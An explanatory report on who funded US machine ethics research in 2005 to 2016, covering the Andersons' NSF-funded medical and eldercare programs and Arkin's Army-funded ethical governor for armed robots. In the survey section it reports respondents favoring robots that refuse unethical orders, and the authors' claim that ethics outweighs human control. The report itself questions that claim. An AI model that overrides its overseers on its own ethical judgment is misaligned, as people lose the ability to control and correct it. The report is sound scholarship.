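# Who Paid for Machine Ethics, 2005 to the Mid-2010s: Science Foundation Grants, Army and Navy Money, and Their Effects

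## What was machine ethics, and how did American agencies pay for research like it?

Machine ethics is research on making machines whose own behavior toward people is ethically acceptable. It became a named field in the early 2000s, when a few philosophers and computer scientists argued that software was beginning to make choices with moral weight and that someone should work out how it ought to make them. In the United States, much of the early money came from three federal bodies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main civilian agency for basic research outside medicine. The Army Research Office (ARO) and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) pay for science for the armed services, much of it at universities.

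The problem arises when a care robot brings an old man his evening pills and he refuses them. The robot can let the matter drop, come back in an hour, or call a nurse. Dropping the matter could make him ill, but nagging him or reporting every refusal overrides his right to decide about his own body. The right choice depends on the pill, since a missed vitamin matters less than a missed heart drug, and on how long the dose can safely wait. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose work the NSF supported, wrote a program for this case. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the harm that skipping it could do, the good it should do, and the number of hours before the harm sets in or the good is lost. The program uses this information to work out when to remind the patient and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a person.

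Machine ethics differs from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with the conduct of people in matters such as hacking, software ownership and privacy. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, presented the new field as an extension of the old one, from what people do with their computers to what the machines do. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, distinguished ethics for users, which makes people responsible for keeping machines out of wrongful uses, from ethics for machines, which requires the machine to have principles of its own or a procedure for finding them.

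Machine ethics differs from ordinary product safety in degree. If a toaster catches fire, we may blame its designers but never the toaster. Allen and colleagues argued that holding designers responsible protects people too little once a machine acts on its own in settings its engineers did not foresee, because such a machine can avoid harm only by considering possible harm when it chooses. The philosopher James Moor distinguished "implicit" ethical agents, which are designed to avoid bad behavior, from "explicit" ones, which represent ethical principles and calculate from them. Most early researchers wanted to build explicit agents, partly because a machine that works from principles can give a reason for what it did. They mostly set aside whether a machine could be a full moral agent, with free will and a mind. Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about machine minds but held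 that the engineering could go ahead regardless.

Machine ethics involved little engineering at first. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, counted three presentations related to working programs at the first machine ethics symposium, held in 2005 by the AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence. He called them "pretty primitive"; most of the rest were philosophy, law or proposals. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), a published conversation by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson recalled that at the turn of the century most people considered machine ethics science fiction. He and Susan Anderson therefore kept to small practical problems, hoping to convince scientists that the need was real. The field had little to show a panel of reviewers, which probably helps to explain why its first federal award was an exploratory grant, a type that NSF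 staff could make without outside review.

### The researchers

Michael Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* profiles the married couple and the robot they programmed. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used Army money to design an "ethical governor", a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules before a robot can carry it out. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, led a study for the Navy on the risks and ethics of military robots.

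The Navy's largest award in this field went to a team led by Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies how people learn norms and how they blame one another. Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tries to express moral reasoning in formal logic so that a robot can check its decisions by proof.

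Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University, wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), which brought the subject to a wider readership. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that he and Wallach wanted to know how to make the machines already under construction morally better, and that they tried not to prejudge what morality is.

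### How a grant comes about

An agency usually starts by publishing a call for proposals, which may be narrow or may stay open for years and cover whole sciences. The National Science Foundation's *Ethics Education in Science and Engineering (EESE)* (2005) invited only proposals to improve the teaching of ethics to graduate students, which ruled out a plan for an ethical robot. The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Contracts, Grants, Cooperative Agreements, and Other Transactions* (2004) ran from April 2004 to the end of September 2006 and covered subjects from helicopter aerodynamics to microbiology. It also describes how a proposal moved through a defense office in more detail than most such documents do.

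ARO named an official for each topic and strongly urged applicants to contact that official before writing anything long. An applicant could then send a white paper, a short outline of the idea, and if staff liked it they might ask for a full proposal. ARO received several hundred proposals a year and could pay for only some of them. Staff first judged each one on its scientific merit, its possible contribution to the Army's mission and whether money was likely to be available, and they could decline it without further review. Proposals that passed went to outside scientists, unless the applicant had limited review to government reviewers.

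ARO published its criteria in order of weight, with scientific merit first and contribution to the Army mission second, ahead of the team's abilities, its past record and the cost. The staff judged each proposal against the Army's overall program rather than against rival proposals on the same subject, so an unusual idea had to interest the right official and fit the program, but it did not have to beat competitors.

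That official is the program officer, who runs a funding program, talks to applicants and recommends awards. Program officers do not sign the awards themselves; at ARO, only a contracting or grants officer could commit the government's money. Ephraim Glinert was the program officer for all three NSF awards to the Andersons' project. Paul Bello oversaw the 2014 ONR grant, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014). Bello had published with Bringsjord in 2006 on logics for ethically correct robots. Program officers can be colleagues of the people they fund, with their own views about which questions are worth asking, and they apply those views before any reviewer reads a proposal.

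The legal form of an award determines how much say the agency has in the work afterwards. Under a grant, the government funds work for a public purpose and does not expect to take a substantial part in it. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency does expect to take part. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own direct use. In every case the recipient must submit technical and financial reports. Army Research Office staff preferred three-year projects with a summary of the work planned for each year. Some conditions were unrelated to research. For example, a university that took an Army grant had to agree that it did not keep military recruiters off its campus.

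### What the agencies wanted

Congress founded the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to promote the progress of science and to serve the nation's health, prosperity, welfare and defense. Its reviewers ask how good the science is and what wider benefits, or "broader impacts", it may bring. The NSF's *SGER* (2005), the public abstract of the Andersons' first award, a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, shows how loosely an applicant could describe those benefits. The promised benefits were a website, a symposium and, in the longer term, machines that could take over dangerous or unpleasant work and warn people before they did something questionable. The Andersons did not have to tie the project to any department's mission.

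Civilian money was not necessarily neutral. In the abstract of the second award, the National Science Foundation (2011) published the expectation that the work would ease concerns about autonomous systems and "bolster society's support for their development". A sceptic could call this a purpose too, and one that robot manufacturers would share.

The defense offices had to show a connection to war. In 2004, ARO told applicants to explicitly address "the Army uniqueness and relevance" of their research. It justified its whole computing program by the needs of a lighter, faster force, in which unmanned vehicles would carry sensors, relay messages and serve as weapons platforms. Congress had created ONR in 1946 for a similar reason, to support science for future naval power and national security.

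The connection could be remote, however. A page for applicants to the Defense Department's NDSEG graduate fellowships describes research at the Army Research Office (ARO) as the Army's most long-range view, with applications often 20 to 30 years away. ARO's *Staff Research Program*, a 2025 announcement, still refers to science "with potential interest to ARO". Under that wording, an office can pay for research on how people blame each other if someone can imagine a robot that would use the findings, but it cannot fund a topic with no imaginable military use, however good the science.

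Secrecy is less of an issue than one might expect. A 1985 presidential directive set the policy that the products of fundamental research at universities should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where it needs control. Scheutz's team worked in the open. On Tufts University's page for the 2014 project, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, the team lists papers in ordinary journals and conference proceedings and promises to release much of its software as open source. The case for military influence on machine ethics therefore has to rest on which projects got money and what the researchers then chose to study, rather than on hidden results.

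### What the funding records can show

An award abstract is a good source for names, dates and intentions. According to the 2005 abstract, the grant ran from 1 January 2005 to the end of 2006, Chris Armen was an investigator alongside the Andersons, and they planned two prototype programs and a position paper. The abstract was written before the work was done, so readers need later publications to find out whether the programs worked or the paper was written.

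Acknowledgments can be used to trace a finished paper back to its funding. In a paper on moral competence, Malle and Scheutz thanked ONR for support "in part" under grant N00014-14-1-0144 and added that the opinions were their own. In the grant number, N00014 is the code for ONR, 14 is the fiscal year, and the 1 after it marks a grant rather than a contract. The phrase "in part" is standard and doesn't show whether the Navy paid for most of the work or for a month of one student's time. Disclaimers about opinions are also standard, so they aren't evidence for or against independence.

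Lists of a project's publications need even more care. The Tufts University list for the 2014 grant includes one paper from 2011 and one from 2012, so counting every entry as the grant's output would credit the Navy with work that Scheutz finished before the award existed.

Final reports come closest to a full account. The Defense Department keeps its grantees' reports in a central technical library, where many are open to the public, and the NSF has required a short public statement of outcomes since 2010. But grantees write these reports for the agency that funded them and might fund them again, so they have every reason to emphasize what went well.

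The largest gap in the public record is the proposals that failed. ARO treated proposals as privileged before award and disclosed them only for evaluation, and the NSF publishes abstracts only for the work it funds. So nobody can tell from the record how many people sought money to study machine ethics and were refused, or whether an agency turned down a project because the applicant opposed armed robots. Early conversations leave even less of a trace. An official might say by telephone that one version of an idea would interest the Army and another would not. That call may shape a project more than any review, and neither party needs to write it down. A grantee's last duty is to deliver the report, and what officers or weapons designers then did with it is seldom public.

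### The main awards

- 2005: NSF to Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen, for a first exploration of machine ethics.
- 2006: ARO to Ronald Arkin at Georgia Tech, for ethical constraints on armed robots.
- 2007: ONR to Patrick Lin and colleagues at California Polytechnic, for a study of military robots published in 2008.
- 2011: NSF to the University of Hartford, for ethical principles that machines could use across several domains.
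- About 2014: NSF to the University of Hartford, for an eldercare robot guided by an ethical principle.
- 2014: ONR to Matthias Scheutz at Tufts, with Bertram Malle at Brown and Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer, for moral competence in robots.

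## What did the National Science Foundation pay for?

The NSF's first two awards to the University of Hartford totaled $186,874, a small fraction of what the Navy would commit in 2014. Michael and Susan Anderson used these awards, and a third of unknown size, to develop a single method of deriving ethical rules from cases on which ethicists agree. They applied it to medical advice, medicine reminders, driving and the care of the elderly.

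### How exploratory grants worked

The 2005 award was a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, or SGER (pronounced "sugar"). The fullest account of the scheme comes from an evaluation that the NSF commissioned from the research company SRI International. Wagner and Alexander, in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), traced the scheme to a concern in the 1980s that panels of outside scientists favored safe proposals over unusual ones. From 1990, SGER let NSF staff fund proposals without sending them to a panel. Applicants usually discussed the idea with a program officer, then submitted a proposal of a few pages.

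The original limits were $200,000 and two years, and the NSF at some point doubled the dollar limit to $400,000. The Andersons' $110,631 was below both amounts and about twice the average SGER award of $54,000. In fiscal year 2005, the year of the Andersons' award letter, 76 percent of SGER proposals succeeded, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. This comparison slightly overstates how easy SGER grants were to get, because many hopeless ideas were presumably dropped after a first conversation and never proposed.

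Wagner and Alexander counted 4,972 awards over 16 years, worth $284 million. A 2001 review found that SGER took about 0.6 percent of the agency's operating budget, though the rules allowed program officers to spend up to 5 percent. The evaluators judged that more than a tenth of the projects led to transformative results, and they took this high success rate as a sign that officers were still funding fairly safe work. I would treat the one-in-ten figure with caution because it rests on citations, interviews and the grantees' own reports, with no comparison group. The evaluators' description of the procedure is more reliable, since program officers supplied much of it.

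A quarter of the SGER grantees surveyed said that an extremely important reason for choosing the program was that a panel would have found their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too far from the accepted view. A plan to compute ethics could have met any of those objections in 2004, but the Andersons' reasons for choosing SGER are not on record.

Wagner and Alexander date the end of SGER to 2007, when the NSF replaced it with two schemes, EAGER and RAPID. EAGER took over the funding of untested ideas. Stony Brook University describes it as support for early work that could transform a field's ideas or approaches. The Andersons' 2011 EAGER award of $76,243 would also have fit under the old SGER ceiling. Small awards could change what people proposed. Grantome, a database of research grants, has the abstract of another EAGER project, a game to teach ethics to graduate students.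 Its investigator gave up on an electronic version because of the limits of the funding scheme.

### The 2005 award and MedEthEx

The Andersons and Chris Armen promised the National Science Foundation two prototypes. One would use an ethical dimension "to its advantage", a phrase they left vague. The other would learn how much weight to give each duty, so that a theory with several duties could give a definite answer when they conflicted.

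The promised symposium took place on schedule in the fall of 2005. The position paper is probably "Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent" (*AI Magazine*, 2007), in which Anderson and Anderson argued that computer scientists and ethicists had to respect each other's expertise. The award record doesn't show whether the promised website went up. The program that learns about duties is MedEthEx, which the three investigators described in print during the second year of the award.

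They had started with a simpler program, Jeremy, described in Anderson, Anderson and Armen's *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). It applies Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant the action would be, from –2 to 2, and how likely that effect is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. An action that is very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1 = 0.8) and somewhat likely to displease another greatly (0.5 × –2 = –1.0) scores –0.2. The team dropped this theory because, as most ethicists agree, it can justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

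The team turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and told people to use their intuition. The team wanted to replace intuition with a rule learned from cases. To keep the project small, they chose medicine, where a standard textbook lists only four duties and where they thought ethicists agree more than in other fields.

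MedEthEx deals with one dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should the worker try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the refusal? Three duties bear on the choice, and each option gets a whole-number score on each:

- **Preventing harm.** +2 if the option will probably prevent severe harm, +1 if it will prevent some harm, 0 if no harm is at stake, and –1 or –2 if it will probably let some or severe harm happen.
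- **Doing good.** The same scale, for improvements in the patient's quality of life.
- **Respecting autonomy.** –1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

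Suppose a man's long-held religious belief leads him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on harm, +2 on good and –1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores –2, –2 and +2. The program uses the differences between the options, so accepting scores –4 on harm, –4 on good and +3 on autonomy relative to trying again. The ethicists' answer is to accept his refusal, because the decision concerns his own body and is fully his own.

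The team trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. In the table, each set of scores gives harm first, then good, then autonomy.

| Patient who refuses | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Right answer minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | +2, +2, –1 | –2, –2, +2 | Accept | –4, –4, +3 |
| Refuses a drug that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumor | 0, +1, –1 | 0, –1, +1 | Accept | 0, –2, +2 |
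| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him some more months, convinced he has no cancer | +1, +1, –1 | –1, –1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, –2 |
| Refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, –1 | 0, –2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, –2 |

The team had told the NSF that the program would learn weights, but two rows of the table are enough to prove that simple weights cannot work here. If the weights of the three duties are *H*, *G* and *A*, trying again wins in the chemotherapy case only if 2*H* + 2*G* is greater than 2*A*, so *H* + *G* must be greater than *A*. Accepting wins in the antibiotic case only if 3*A* is greater than 4*H* + 4*G*. But the first condition makes 4*H* + 4*G* greater than 4*A*, so no positive weights satisfy both.

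The team used inductive logic programming instead, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. They made the wrong examples by swapping the two options in each training case. The result is a rule with four alternative conditions. One option is better than the other if any of these holds:

- its autonomy score is at least 3 higher;
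- its harm score is no more than 1 lower, its good score no more than 3 lower and its autonomy score no more than 1 lower;
- its harm score is at least 1 higher, and its autonomy score is no more than 2 lower;
- its good score is at least 3 higher, and its autonomy score is no more than 2 lower.

Accepting a refusal can score 3 points higher on autonomy than challenging it only if the refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker always accepts such a refusal, even if the patient will die. The worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or give up a large benefit.

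The rule also covers patients outside the training set. If the man with the infection refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumor, accepting his refusal scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. Trying again then leads by 4 on both harm and good and trails by only 2 on autonomy. Trying again meets the condition on harm and accepting meets none of the conditions, so the worker should try again.

This dilemma has only 18 possible cases, given three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit, and two kinds of refusal. Anderson and colleagues reported that the rule learned from four cases gave the right answer in the other 14, and they took this as support for their approach. The support is weak because the right answers came from the published views of two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist, so no outsider checked them. The team also emphasized that the rule puts more weight on harm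 than on lost benefit, as Ross had argued. But they had introduced that difference themselves by pairing a patient who stood to lose a small benefit, where the right answer was to accept the refusal, with one who stood to lose the same benefit and suffer some harm, where it was to try again.

A larger limit is that a person must do the scoring. The hard part of the dilemma is usually deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the user has to decide that before the program can compute anything. The team did build a questionnaire to guide users through the scores. They also had a sensible reason to begin with a machine that only advises, since people would accept it more readily than one that acts, and a human would still make the decision.

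### The reminder robot

Four years later, *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) described how the Andersons had programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to follow a rule of this kind when reminding patients to take their medicine. The robot can walk to the patient, bring the medicine, speak, and email the person in charge. The doctor supplies figures for the possible harm and benefit and for the hours until each takes full effect, and these determine how the scores for the three duties change over time. The robot reminds the patient once the rule ranks reminding above leaving the patient alone. It notifies the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

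The published rule for the robot is almost the same as MedEthEx's, but it drops the condition that the patient's refusal be less than fully autonomous. The robot should challenge the patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. The Andersons assumed that the patient was a competent adult, and none of the doctor's inputs covers the patient's reasons for refusing. So the robot would report the man with the religious objection, although MedEthEx would have his doctor accept the refusal. The robot's rule is cruder, but one can defend it, since a robot that cannot judge a patient's reasons should call someone who can.

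As far as the Andersons knew, this was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They presented it as a first demonstration and gave no figures on how patients responded to it. The robot is hard to trace to either NSF award, because it appeared after the first ended in 2006 and before the next began in September 2011.

*Robot Be Good* also introduced EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", an imagined machine with a wider range of tasks. EthEl keeps a list of possible actions, such as charging its battery, visiting residents or fetching a nurse, and scores each one against its duties. Whenever circumstances change, it sorts the list again and performs the top action. In a later version of the story, a resident who is deep in conversation puts off his medicine, and EthEl doesn't insist because the medicine is only for comfort. Once he is close to serious pain and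 still ignores the reminder, it fetches a nurse.

### The 2011 award and GenEth

In 2011 the Andersons proposed to generalize their work. According to *EAGER*, NSF's public abstract of the award, they would build a tool for discovering ethical principles in any area where machines deal with people and check the results by "independent consultation". The award ran to the end of May 2015 and came to about $20,000 a year.

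Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer" that an ethicist uses by entering cases. It was finished software that other people could download. Franz, the company whose programming language the Andersons used, credits NSF awards and the couple's two universities on its *GenEth* page, so the NSF did not pay for all of it.

MedEthEx came with three fixed duties, whereas GenEth starts with none. The ethicist describes two possible actions, names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for the driver's wishes, and marks which action is right. GenEth adds a duty to maximize any feature present in the right action and a duty to minimize any feature present in the wrong one. It starts with a rule that treats all actions as equally good, then narrows the rule until it excludes all the wrong examples. If two cases have identical scores but opposite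 answers, GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist must find a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, gave the example of a car that must decide whether to take over from its driver. They entered six cases. In one, the driver is far above the speed limit for no good reason, and the car should take control. In another, the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, and the car should not intervene. One condition of the resulting rule gives the right answer in both cases. It says that taking control is better if doing so improves the speed-keeping score by at least 1 point and lowers the harm-prevention score by no more than 1. In the hospital case, taking control would lower the harm-prevention score by 2, so the condition is not met.

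Six cases are too few, however. Another condition in the same rule makes an action better if it improves lane-keeping by 1 point, whatever its effect on the other duties, and a third does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. If the only way to avoid a pedestrian is to swerve out of the lane, the lane condition favors staying and the harm condition favors swerving, so the rule ranks each option above the other. A rule can therefore fit every example it was derived from and still give no usable answer in the sort of emergency that people worry about most. The Andersons acknowledged that a rule drawn from so few cases could not cover everything, and they expected further cases to refine it.

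To check the rules, the Andersons ran what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's, and they compared their system's choices with those of ethicists. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions across four areas: medicine reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. About 60 percent of the questions repeated cases from the training, and the rest were new. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 percent, matched the system's. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on each question.

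One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85 percent. The other four each agreed with it 75 to 89 percent of the time. This is evidence that the rules are not eccentric, and it fulfills the promise of independent consultation better than anything the team had done for MedEthEx. But the headline figure covers both new questions and cases the system had already learned, and agreement on the learned cases mainly shows that other ethicists accept the training answers. The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. That would probably work, but it would also do part of the ethicists' thinking for them.

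The ethicists disagreed with the system most over refusals of treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. The team had chosen medicine in 2006 because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. By 2015 Anderson and Anderson were arguing that this dilemma was too sensitive for a machine to handle, and that consensus was clearer in the areas where robots would actually be used. They also held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

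### The eldercare robot

The Andersons' third award was for a robot much like EthEl. Grantome has the abstract but not the amount or dates. The award number, 1449155, suggests 2014, since the other two numbers begin with the last two digits of their years. The Andersons also credited the award in their 2015 paper. Michael Anderson again described the work as exploratory.

He promised to list the ethically significant actions of an eldercare robot, derive a principle for ranking them, and validate the principle with an Ethical Turing Test. The principle would then guide a UBR-1, a robot made by Unbounded Robotics, first in a simulated assisted-living home and then as a physical robot in a laboratory.

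The project largely delivered this, though on a different robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, reported on the method in both a simulated and a real robot. Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute in Germany, supplied the control software, and the team used a Nao again. The robot has six actions: charging, reminding, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who will not comply, and notifying the person in charge. It ranks them by seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready and not standing still too long. It can repeat the ranking about ten times a second, so its behavior can change as soon as the situation does. The bibliography site researchr lists a 2017 conference paper on the same system. By then the Andersons had extended one idea from a program that advises doctors to a robot that uses a learned principle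 to choose its actions throughout the day, though only in a laboratory and from a short list.

### What small grants meant for the field

The exploratory scheme, SGER, suited machine ethics at the start. The work fell between philosophy and computer science, so a review panel would have needed members from both fields, but an SGER grant needed only one interested official. Ephraim Glinert was the Andersons' program officer throughout, which gave them unusual continuity and meant that one person handled a good part of the field's civilian funding.

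The drawback was that the work stayed small. Wagner and Alexander found that SGER projects were too short to train students, and new fields grow largely through students. The Andersons wrote the main Hartford papers, with Armen as a coauthor on the early ones and Berenz on the later ones. Hartford had no laboratory of doctoral students who went on to start groups elsewhere.

The usual next step after an exploratory grant was a regular one. Two-thirds of the SGER grantees in the survey had used their results for a regular proposal or planned to, and of those known to have applied, 73 percent had won an award by the time of the survey. The Andersons instead received a second exploratory award, almost five years after the first ended, and then a third. The record does not show whether reviewers had rejected regular proposals from them or they had never submitted any. Wagner and Alexander found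 that when a panel turned down a regular proposal, program officers sometimes suggested reworking a promising part of it as an SGER, which may have happened here.

Other NSF money for ethical reasoning in robots during these years is hard to identify. Ronald Arkin and Matthias Scheutz worked on robots that would protect patients' dignity, but that work cannot be counted in the total without a confirmed award number or amount. Award 1849068 is easy to identify but came after the period. It supported *Case-based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, a paper for a conference on robot ethics and standards.

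By 2016, machine ethics no longer depended on exploratory grants. NSF's call for proposals *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, with a first deadline that December, invited research on physical systems that were "cognizant, taskable, reflective, ethical, and knowledge-rich". Researchers who wanted to build an ethical robot could now answer an open call, twelve years after the Andersons had won over a single program officer.

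## What did the Army pay for?

Ten years before the NSF invited proposals for ethical machines, the Army Research Office (ARO) gave Ronald Arkin $300,000 to work out how an armed robot could obey the laws of war. Arkin, three graduate students and an undergraduate at Georgia Tech surveyed opinion on robots that kill, designed a control system that would hold fire when the law required it, and tried out parts of it in simulation. Arkin also argued that robots might one day fight more ethically than soldiers, and this claim drew more attention than the software.

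### How Arkin got the money

Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, that the idea was his. He said he brought up robot ethics at a strategy meeting on the Army's future research, where robots were a main topic, and to his surprise "wasn't laughed out of the room". It was still "a hard sell". The Army gave him far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants had, and he suggested that the amount might reflect the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

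If this is accurate, the Army funded research on a problem that Arkin brought to it, not one it had already identified. He already had ties to the military, and a philosopher with the same idea would probably not have been at the meeting. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), a talk to a defense industry audience, listed six of his earlier projects for DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, along with work for several Army and Navy offices.

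In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a paper from the project's first year, Arkin and Moshkina pointed out that the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the killings at Haditha had arguably put American troops in Iraq at greater risk and damaged the United States' image. The Army was also moving toward ground robots that carry weapons. Arkin could therefore easily meet ARO's demand for Army relevance.

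Arkin calls the award a contract in his papers, but the 1 after the 06 in its number, W911NF-06-1-0252, marks a grant, as it does in Navy award numbers. The cover of his final report to ARO, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), gives the period as 1 July to 30 November 2006, but the text describes a three-year project and lists work from 2007, 2008 and 2009. The year on the cover is probably a typing error.

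The money went mostly to students. It paid for half the time of each of the three graduate students, a bit more than a third of the undergraduate's time and a tenth of Arkin's. Arkin reported one journal article, six conference papers, a book and 26 talks, a few of which he had yet to give. One of the students, Alan Wagner, later joined a robot ethics laboratory at Penn State, so the Army grant, unlike the smaller NSF awards to Hartford, helped train a researcher for the field.

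### The survey

Arkin and Lilia Moshkina, another of the graduate students, spent the first year on a survey that asked people to compare a human soldier with two kinds of robot. One kind acts as an extension of a soldier, and a person decides every use of lethal force. The other is autonomous, which means that a person gives it a mission and it then makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. Moshkina and Arkin based the questions on the assumption that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers.

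Moshkina and Arkin (2007), in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, reported that acceptance fell as human control decreased. Averaged over six roles, from reconnaissance to crowd control, 85 percent of respondents accepted a soldier, 73 percent a robot under a soldier's control and 51 percent an autonomous robot. For situations in which the soldier or robot takes human life, the figures were 68, 56 and 33 percent. Arkin wrote in the final report that 56 percent of respondents rejected killing by an autonomous robot, in both open war and covert operations.

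So most respondents rejected the kind of robot that Arkin was designing with the rest of the money, one that decides for itself whether to kill but obeys the law. They may have thought that obeying the law was not enough, or doubted that a robot could do so.

Sixty-six percent of respondents wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32 percent wanted the same standards, and 2 percent would accept lower ones. Fifty-nine percent agreed that a robot should be able to refuse an order it finds unethical. Answers differed between groups, sometimes in unexpected ways.

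| Respondents | Number | Accept killing by an autonomous robot | Want higher standards for robots | Would let a robot refuse an unethical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 430 | 33% | 66% | 59% |
| Robotics researchers | 234 | 31% | 67% | 56% |
| People with military experience | 127 | 44% | 58% | 60% |
| People with policymaking experience | 69 | 45% | 62% | 49% |
| General public | 116 | 25% | 70% | 66% |

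Some respondents belonged to more than one group. People with military experience were more willing than roboticists to let a robot refuse an order, perhaps because soldiers are trained to obey only lawful orders. Moshkina and Arkin concluded from the 59 percent that people think it more important for a robot to behave ethically than to stay under human control. That is a lot to conclude from one question, since someone can want a robot to refuse to shoot prisoners without wanting it to overrule people in general.

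The sample was also far from representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited roboticists through professional newsletters, conferences and online newsgroups. They reached others through articles in publications such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*, discussion groups, and handouts to Army cadets at Georgia Tech. They also emailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon and received 13 replies. Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots, and only 11 percent were women.

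Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that their respondents had selected themselves and did not fully represent the groups they came from. They ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they thought they had covered best. Of the people who left the survey unfinished, 43 percent stopped when the questions about soldiers and lethal robots began, and Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. If they were right, the survey lost some of the strongest opponents of armed robots, and 56 percent is probably too low even for the people who started it.

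The survey seems to have had little effect on the design. Arkin finished his 117-page design report the same year the survey closed, and the survey report cites it as the reason for asking about emotions in robots. Arkin built guilt into his design, though more respondents thought a military robot would benefit from sympathy (59 percent) than from guilt (49 percent).

### The design

A robot's ordinary control program uses sensor data to propose actions, such as following a road or attacking a vehicle. Arkin wanted to add four parts to this program.

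The ethical governor sits between the control program and the weapons and checks each proposed attack. Arkin took the name from the device with which James Watt kept steam engines running within safe limits. The governor works with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and say which targets the robot must attack. Call the prohibitions that are active on a mission *F* and the obligations *O*. Each rule is a statement that is either true or false of the situation, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". The governor lets an attack go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does:

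attack permitted ⇔ (for every *f* in *F*, *f* is false) and (for some *o* in *O*, *o* is true)

Before this test, a person must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If an attack passes, the governor looks for a way to carry it out that keeps harm to civilians within a set limit. Otherwise, the governor blocks the attack and gives the reason, so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

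Under this rule, a robot with no obligations never fires, while a robot with no prohibitions may fire at anything an obligation covers. A missing obligation therefore loses the Army a target, but a missing prohibition may lead the robot to kill someone it should have spared. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defended the requirement for an obligation in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that a robot should not kill merely because the law permits it. The requirement makes the robot more restrained than a soldier in one respect but harsher in another. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, out of pity or doubt, but the governor cannot hold back once an order requires the attack and nothing forbids it.

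Ethical behavioral control would apply the limits earlier. A robot of this type builds its actions out of simpler behaviors, and Arkin wanted to write the constraints into each one so that the robot would seldom propose an unlawful attack. This part seems never to have been built, since Arkin listed prototypes of the other three parts in his final report but none of this one.

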